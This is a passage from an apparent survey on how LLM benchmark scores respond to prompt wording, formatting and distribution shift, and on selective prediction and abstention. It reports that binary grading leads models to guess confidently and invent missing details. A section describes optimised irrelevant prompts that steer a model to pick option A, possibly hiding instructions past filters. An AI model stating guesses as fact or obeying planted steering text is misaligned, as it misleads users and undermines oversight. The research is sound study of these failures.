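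A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so *JudgeSense* (2026) argues, in reply to Hua and colleagues, that if a judge reduces a benchmark's sensitivity to prompts, the judge's own sensitivity must be measured. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led GPT-4o-mini to prefer the same response on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven of ten. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that minor changes to the prompt can shift a judge's alignment score by one to five points, although its example, deleting an instruction to give 1.0 by default, arguably changes the prompt's meaning. These results do little to weaken Hua and colleagues' findings, because their judge only had to compare an answer with a reference, which is much easier than choosing the better of two responses, and its verdicts closely matched those of the human raters.

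### Typing errors and newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the clean prompt to the worst variant in each group.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added personas and other context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
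| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Padding is the closest of these to the formats of 2023, and it barely affects the two commercial models. Damaged words still affect every model, but the default typo setting is harsh. It gives each word a 50% chance of selection, and few people make that many typos.

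Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under some variant of the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where V_item reflects some questions being harder than others, and V_prompt is the average variance within a question. A question that the model gets right under every variant adds nothing to V_prompt, and one that it gets right under half of them adds the most. V_prompt made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This doesn't mean that wording decides half of a model's score. A model that is nearly always right has little variance to divide, so a few changed answers can make up a large share of it. Each test was also run only once, so V_prompt includes any randomness in the model's output.

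The same caution applies to their finding that a single change to the prompts changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Any swap in rank counts, including one between two models with almost equal scores.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested milder errors, with one wrong character in 10% of the words. When each wrong character came from a neighbouring key, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With high reasoning effort it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. These tests used samples of only 100 questions, so the difference between the two drops may be partly due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the damage from altered words only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

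On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean prompts, 84.0% with filler words such as "um", 70.6% with keyboard slips and 56.9% with swapped letters. Typos probably do more harm because the tokeniser splits a misspelling such as "expkains" into unusual fragments, where "explains" would be one or two familiar tokens. Filler words lengthen a prompt but leave its other words whole.

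Some of that loss may not be prompt sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues report that numbers dominate the failures on GSM8K, and a typo that turns 48 into 49 changes the problem. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of mathematical expressions for this reason. The same issue may affect *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), where the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% to 65% at the highest severity. Milder changes had little effect, but the highest level includes questions with impossible premises, which are not just rewordings of the originals.

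### Formats that arrive with a document

When a system retrieves documents, the user no longer controls their formatting. One page may be HTML and the next plain text, so the format, which is irrelevant to the answer, varies from question to question, much as backgrounds vary between photographs. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) converted the same retrieved passages into four formats and counted how often an answer changed between correct and incorrect.

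Mistral-7B was tested on questions it could already answer, with passages that contained the answer. HTML formatting turned 9.3% of its answers from right to wrong and 3.7% from wrong to right. Markdown, a lighter markup, turned 4.0% from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The Markdown changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 70.4%, although about one answer in thirteen had changed.

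On a second benchmark, the share of answers unaffected by format was 94.0% with text matching and 93.8% with a language model as judge, so the scoring method doesn't explain the sensitivity. Reasoning also didn't help on a set of cases chosen for their difficulty, where DeepSeek-V3 was unaffected by format 94.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, 87.0%. Yang and colleagues reduced the sensitivity by training Llama 3.1 8B to give the correct answer for both the original and the altered version of a passage. The share of its answers unaffected by format rose from 90.8% to 96.3% on questions and documents from other sources.

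### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) added instructions that were irrelevant to the question. A language model wrote 24 candidates about a persona, ritual or style, and a filter rejected any that used words related to the task. The search kept the five that gave the best accuracy, had the model write 24 variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds.

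On Qwen3.5-27B, the prompts found this way averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for an optimiser that was allowed to describe the task and 59.8% for a standard request to think step by step. Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make the model choose option A. The prompts they found did so on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to choose A.

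The gains in accuracy probably arose because the standard prompts were producing answers that the scoring program could not read or that ended too early. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 54% on GSM8K under one of the standard prompts, even though a model of that size can do school arithmetic and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5%. Gibberish that kept only the instructions about output format raised accuracy on GPQA as much as the coherent prompts did, which also supports this explanation.

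The steering towards option A is harder to dismiss, because gibberish prompts produced it only 57% of the time. But the steering prompts had some connection to their purpose, since the search targeted themes of primacy, which hint at choosing what comes first. Where a hint was harder to give, steering mostly failed on the largest model, which produced prime numbers 15% of the time, against 66% when directly ordered to. The prompts also transferred poorly between models and tasks. Batorski and colleagues leave open whether such text could carry hidden instructions past a filter, which would matter more for safety than a few points on a benchmark.

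### How real prompts change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied changes that occurred naturally, rather than artificial ones such as colons, deliberate typos and invented rituals. It used WildChat, a collection of a million queries people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. The study kept the opening prompts in English and divided them by date, region and type of user (early or late adopters, with low, medium or high use).

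Each comparison used two copies of the same small model, both fine-tuned on real prompts and the OpenAI models' replies. One copy trained on prompts from a different group or an earlier period than the test prompts. The other, called the oracle, trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy answered the test prompts better. The reference distribution is known exactly because it is the fine-tuning data, so this is distribution shift in the full sense.

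MAUVE measures the shift by turning prompts into vectors, sorting the vectors into clusters and comparing how often each set of prompts falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means two sets are alike, and random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The table gives averages over three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| What differed from the test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
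|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The abstract reports a performance drop with a "73% average loss", which means that the shifted model lost 73% of comparisons on average, not that instruction following fell by 73%. A judge can prefer one reply nearly every time because of a small but consistent difference, so these figures show that the shifted models were worse, but not by how much.

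Shift over time had a modest effect. The shifted model lost only slightly more often than it won, though its losses and the measured shift both grew with the delay. The two copies also shared some data from the early months, which would narrow the gap between them. In a sample of prompts that Seegmiller and Preum read, the later ones tended to be longer and to contain more explicit instructions about format.

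The results for types of user are more surprising, because the shifted models lost almost as often as they did across regions even though these prompts differed least by MAUVE. MAUVE may miss differences that affect the judge's choices. Or the oracle may have had an unfair advantage, because heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. Removing exact duplicates would leave these near-copies in both the oracle's training data and the test set, which would help the oracle much as near-duplicates and familiar styles helped CLIP.

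A general chat model trains on prompts from many kinds of people, so it should lose less performance than a model tuned on 10,000 prompts from one group. The experiment more closely resembles a company fine-tuning a small model on its first customers' requests and then opening the service to everyone else.

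## When a model should decline to answer

Some questions will defeat a model however its user words them. The model can then abstain, which means withholding a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. (A refusal is different, because it declines a request for being harmful and not because the answer is uncertain.)

Whether a model should decline to answer depends more on how likely its answer is to be wrong than on how unfamiliar the question is. Research on image classifiers often linked this decision to unfamiliarity, which is a poor guide to error for questions in ordinary language. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, whose first author is Adam Kalai, reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at "What is Adam Kalai's birthday?", although the prompt requested an answer only if it knew. That question has a very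 familiar form. By contrast, "If every glorp is a snib and every snib is a wug, is every glorp a wug?" contains three invented words but is easy to answer. A detector of unfamiliar text might well flag the second question and pass the first.

### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, a system produces an answer ŷ and a confidence score c for each question, and gives the answer only if c reaches a threshold γ. Two numbers describe how it does on n questions with correct answers yᵢ:

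coverage(γ) = (number of questions with cᵢ ≥ γ) / n

selective risk(γ) = (number with cᵢ ≥ γ and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / (number with cᵢ ≥ γ)

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those answers.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
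| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

If the system answers all ten questions, it gets 40% of them wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers eight and gets two wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces coverage to 30% and selective risk to zero, because the system answers only three questions and gets them all right, but it also withholds correct answers to questions 5, 6 and 8.

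Only the order of the scores matters here. If someone halved every score and the threshold, the system would answer the same questions. Calibration is stricter because it requires that answers with confidence 0.8 be right 80% of the time.

### Why confidence fails on new sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied selective prediction under distribution shift in language. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a span of text from the paragraph. They tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, such as questions about news articles or trivia.

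The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the five other datasets, and 18% in the fifth. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers, so Kamath and colleagues treat outlier detection as a different task from deciding when to abstain.

Using the model's highest softmax probability as its confidence didn't work well either. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. If half of those answers came from each source, 62.5% would be right overall, so a calibration check on the mixture would look nearly perfect. Ranking the answers by confidence would still work poorly, because an answer about a news story would get the same score as an answer about a Wikipedia paragraph that was much more likely to be right.

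The correct answer to each question stayed the same, so for the question-answering model this is mostly covariate shift. But a confidence score reduces each question to one number, and how often answers with a given score are correct did change, so anyone who sets a threshold on the score faces concept shift.

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first was right, using the lengths of the passage and answer and the first model's top five probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD mixed with a dataset from another source that did not appear in the test. This raised coverage, the share of questions answered, from 48% to 56% at 80% accuracy. Training on SQuAD alone gave 54%, and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have given 75%. Training on one shift therefore helps modestly with others.

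Confidence was almost useless for spotting questions that the passage doesn't answer. On a version of SQuAD that includes such questions, which look much like the answerable ones, the two confidence methods scored 53% and 54%. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored 49%.

### What changes with free text

BERT could only pick out words from a passage, yet when Kamath and colleagues read 100 of its most confident "errors" on one dataset, 62% were valid alternatives or slightly different spans of the correct text. A chat model can word the same answer in many more ways. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital is Paris" 20%, the most probable wording has only 40%, although the three wordings give the same answer and total 90%.

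Underspecified questions also lack a single right answer, because they leave out something the answer depends on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The useful response is to ask which kind the user means, since knowing more about phones wouldn't help.

A question can also rest on a false premise. "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" assumes that she won three, but she won two. "I don't know" would be a bad reply because it doesn't correct the mistake. The formula for selective risk doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each question has a correct answer yᵢ. A benchmark has to specify whether a correction or a clarifying question counts as an answer, an abstention or an error.

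### Where a confidence score can come from

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigns to its own words, but as the Paris example shows, this mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the phrasing. A variant known as P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading off the probability of "yes". This number still can't be treated as the probability that the answer is right until someone has compared it with graded answers.

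Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. This works through any chat interface, but the model's stated confidence can be far too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately difficult set of expert questions. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 84 points. The lowest error of the ten models was 47 points.

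A third signal is agreement among repeated answers to the same question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes incompatible answers across samples as a sign of confabulation, in which a model answers without enough knowledge to support what it says. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

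H = −Σ_g p_g log p_g,

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. Three differently worded answers that all mean Paris form one group, so H = 0. DeepSeek's three birthdays form three groups, so H = log 3 ≈ 1.1, the maximum for three samples. The method costs several times as much as a single answer, and it misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model with an old cutoff names the former governor of Pennsylvania every time, the entropy is zero.

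The last signal comes from the model's hidden states. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on these states to estimate, at every token of the model's reasoning, the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a set value, the system stops and abstains, which also saves computation. They prove that if the estimates are exact, this rule never does worse than always answering.

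Real estimates are not exact, but they were useful. Phi-3, a small open model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the system abstained on 90% of them, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods. Out of every hundred problems, it therefore gave about six right answers and withheld about ten more that were also right. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a supply of graded problems, so most users of commercial models can't use it.

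### Conformal guarantees and what they assume

All these signals leave open where to put the threshold. Conformal methods choose it with a guarantee. Suppose a developer has n graded questions from the right source and will accept a probability α of giving a wrong answer. Let W(γ) be the number of those questions that the system would answer wrongly at threshold γ. The developer takes the lowest threshold for which

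(W(γ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 questions and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The probability that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible draws of questions. This holds even if the confidence score is bad, though a bad score makes the system abstain more often.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas selective risk is the share of answered questions that the system gets wrong. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong satisfies the guarantee, although its selective risk is 50%. Because the guarantee is an average, it also doesn't ensure that the limit holds for any particular group of users.

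The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the graded questions and the next one is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but distribution shift violates it. At confidence 0.6, Kamath and colleagues' model was wrong on about 20% of familiar questions and 55% of others, and no one could have calculated the second figure from the familiar questions alone. Weighting the graded questions can restore the guarantee, but only if the developer knows how much more common each kind of question will be in use than in the graded set.

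*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows the practical effect using a simpler method with no formal guarantee. The study used graded trivia questions to convert P(True) into a probability of being right for 12 small open models, then applied the same conversion to PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. When the models answered only if that probability was at least 75%, they answered 29% of the questions, and on average fewer than 75% of those answers were right. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to trivia made the models too cautious instead.

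### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Models often guess even though uncertainty signals exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this to the way benchmarks grade them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above 0. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so on this account they keep selecting for guessing.

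*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA Verified was drawn. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly. o4-mini therefore ranks first on accuracy. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower original score came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

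The classic remedy is to penalise errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). If the model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, then t = L/(1 + L), and solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.8, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.8/0.2 = 4. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so the model should abstain. For t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the same model should answer. Right-or-wrong grading corresponds to t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

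Other scales lead to the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − t. This is the first scale multiplied by 1 − t, which keeps the large penalties at high targets from dominating an average over several targets.

Penalties for errors are old, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that a benchmark should state the penalty rule in the prompt, and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt such a rule. To show how scoring by accuracy discourages caution, they had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are derived from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

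| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

Requiring just two samples to agree before a model answered removed far more errors than right answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who reports only accuracy therefore has a reason not to use this method.

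*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more radical objection, denying that incentives cause models to guess. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so it has no alternative to guessing, and rewards change the style of its output but not the need to produce some. Language models can only generate text, but "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The objection doesn't address the separate issue of whether a model abstains on the right questions.

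### Who sets the target

Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. The ideal penalty would reflect such differences, but it depends on the use and the user, so they propose stating the threshold t explicitly, even if the value is arbitrary. This is fair in an examination because every model faces the same known rule. They acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold in ordinary use, so a developer has to choose one for them.

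The choice of penalty can change which product looks better. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) used a penalty of 4 to compare three commercial systems that answer from a collection of documents. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three. Google's system had the highest accuracy, at 96.8%, and almost never abstained. OpenAI's scored highest at every penalty from 1 to 9. At a penalty of 4, Google's came second, with 0.79 to CustomGPT.ai's 0.77. At a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai's came second, with about 0.65 to Google's 0.59, calculated from the published rates.

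Part of that difference comes from what counts as an error. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents did not contain the answer, and Do Rosario and colleagues penalised any answer to them, even a true one. Google's system answered in 53 of 54 such trials and was right in 33. Someone who only needs a correct answer would accept those 33. A company that wants answers only from its own files would count all 53 as failures, so a high probability of being right is not always enough reason to answer.

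### Whether stating the rule changes behaviour

A stated rule helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and act on the estimate. When Kalai and colleagues put the rule in the prompt, their four models abstained more as t rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that models responded to it even less. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost everything, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to use those estimates when deciding whether to answer.

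Their results support only part of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, using an external rule to apply the right threshold to each model's stated confidence improved every score. But all ten scores stayed below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining. The stated confidences were useful but much too high, so the models failed both at estimating their chance of being right and at deciding when to answer.

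Moon separated the two failures. In one test, the prompt gave each of 12 small models its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Lack of self-knowledge can't explain that score, because the prompt supplied the probability. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but their abstention on ordinary questions still rose by only about three points when the threshold t went from 0.5 to 0.9.

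The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. With t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention in the 12 models from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. An evaluation that reported only the 91% might present these models as cautious, when they were mostly responding to the added line.

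Confidence can still influence abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits the chance of abstaining to a model's confidence and the difficulty of the question. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, caused it. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%, so confidence can affect the decision even when the decision doesn't change at the stated threshold.

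These experiments tested finished models, most of them small or no longer current, so they don't refute the argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues mainly claim that scoring influences which models developers build and choose, an effect that would come through training. Even in training, a better scoring rule may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt put varying confidence targets in the prompt and rewarded the model by the rule matching each target, but the model's hallucination rate hardly changed between targets.

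## How well language models abstain and how they are trained to

A model should abstain when it doesn't know an answer that someone else does, such as a detail of an obscure court case, and when the question omits information needed to answer it. For example, if a dog owner says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, no amount of knowledge would let a model answer without the dog's weight. Doing well on one kind of question is little evidence of doing well on the other, so it matters which kind a benchmark contains.

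### Questions that nobody could answer

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who mostly collected questions with something wrong or missing. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the background from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question. The 20 datasets cover six scenarios and contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones.

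Pointing out the flaw in a question counts as abstaining. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small Llama model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, two open reasoning models and several checkpoints from partway through post-training. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

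All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on one dataset per scenario. The table gives each model's recall, with invented examples of each scenario.

| Scenario | Example | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many people will live on Mars in 2150? | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
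| Subjective | Is it wrong to eat meat? | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Unclear intent | How far is Springfield? | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Missing context | Ann bought some pens at £2 each. What did she spend? | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | Why did Napoleon move to Canada? | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Stale | Who won last night's election? | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The percentages appear to come from samples of about 100 questions or fewer per dataset, so small differences mean little. But all three models missed about a third or more of the problems that lacked context and the questions with false premises.

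The low scores on stale questions may partly be an artefact of outdated labels. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled these questions unanswerable if the answer had changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among their models. A newer model may have learned the new answer, and if Pan and colleagues kept the old labels, giving that answer would count as a failure to abstain. Gemini 3 had the lowest recall on this dataset and the highest accuracy on the dataset's answerable questions, which fits this explanation.

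### What reasoning training does

Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% worse on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary chat models they were built from. The researchers had expected reasoning to help, since working through a problem might reveal that something is missing. Abstention fell even on maths and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. The models often made up the missing information and carried on. Raising one model's limit on reasoning tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

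In a related test, Kirichenko and colleagues tracked abstention in one family of open models through post-training. Training on example replies and human preferences improved abstention in most scenarios but worsened it when questions lacked context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, then reduced abstention. They suspect that the example replies included few questions with missing context, and that the clear-cut reward for right answers discouraged caution.

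If so, this is a distribution shift relative to one stage of training. A maths problem with a missing number is ordinary on the web, where students often miscopy homework, but unusual in a training set made of problems with checkable answers. Adding unsolvable problems to that set would change little, though, if abstaining still received no reward.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and later comparisons show much smaller effects. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested the instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B on unanswerable questions without search. The instruct version abstained on 52.8% of them and the reasoning version on 53.3%. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high lowered its abstention by 1.2 points. Reasoning training can harm abstention, but how much seems to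 depend heavily on the training method.

### Signs of an unsolvable problem inside the model

A reasoning model might answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't detect the flaw in the question, or because it detects the flaw and answers anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of the second failure in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used maths problems altered to be unsolvable, such as one that asks for the value of an expression containing an undefined operation ⊗. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to answer "I don't know".

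The models correctly abstained on between 17% and 54% of these problems. In some failures, the model made up a missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and used it to calculate an answer. In the rest, it kept returning to the same difficulty until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens, often after writing that the problem might lack information.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an answer. The model could abstain correctly in more than half of the cases where it had previously run out of tokens. They also trained a linear probe on the models' activations to separate solvable from unsolvable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most models.

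The interruptions are weaker evidence than the probe. A long chain of reasoning can be stopped at many points, which gives the model many chances to produce "I don't know". A follow-up prompt also revealed that the problem was unanswerable by asking the models to explain why. The probe avoids both issues, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to decide anything. Elbadry and colleagues found a similar unused signal for outdated facts.

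When Liu and colleagues monitored the activations for this signal and used it to nudge the model towards abstaining, correct abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. Kirichenko and colleagues also improved abstention with just a system prompt describing when not to answer. Models can often recognise that a question is flawed, so many of these failures come from how they tend to respond to it.

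### Searching for answers that do not exist

Searching can give a model facts it lacks, but it can't answer an unanswerable question, such as who won an election in 2075. Xie and colleagues say a model is over-searching when it keeps searching after further searches have stopped helping. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and topic. They then tested nine models on these questions with and without a search tool.

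With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are the same changes in relative terms. Much of the fall in abstention comes from one model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models declined by only about 2.5 points on average.

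As Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but its abstention kept getting worse and the cost kept rising.

A likely reason is that a search engine nearly always returns something. Few pages state that a question has no answer, so a model gets pages on related topics and can assemble a reply from them. Models abstained much more often when the results included a document stating that the answer was unknown or the premise false. A search that fails to find an answer is also evidence that the question may have none, but models rarely treat it that way. An agent that can take actions besides searching faces a similar choice about when to stop.

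### Facts that the model does not know

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests the other situation, where an answer exists but the model may not know it. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

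If a model gets c of n questions right and i wrong, its two main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

The index is the penalty rule from the previous section with a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, so it scored below Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate.

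Scores have risen a lot since 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. No OpenAI model is in the top three on either measure or on accuracy. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so a direct comparison with the 2025 scores understates the progress. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026.

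Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its index score is 46, and the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Of the 32% it didn't get right, it therefore gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about 22/32, or 69%, which is its hallucination rate.

Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% and its index is 54, which implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Fable therefore gives more right answers than Carbon, but over four times as many wrong ones. On these figures, Carbon is better whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

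A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model answers most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its index is outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate.

### Three rewards instead of two

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) also found that stating a penalty in the prompt hardly ever made 11 leading 2025 models abstain. Developers have therefore tried to train models to abstain.

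The usual method rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold for answering at 50%, by the rule t = L/(1 + L) from the previous section. A developer who wants more caution would choose a larger penalty.

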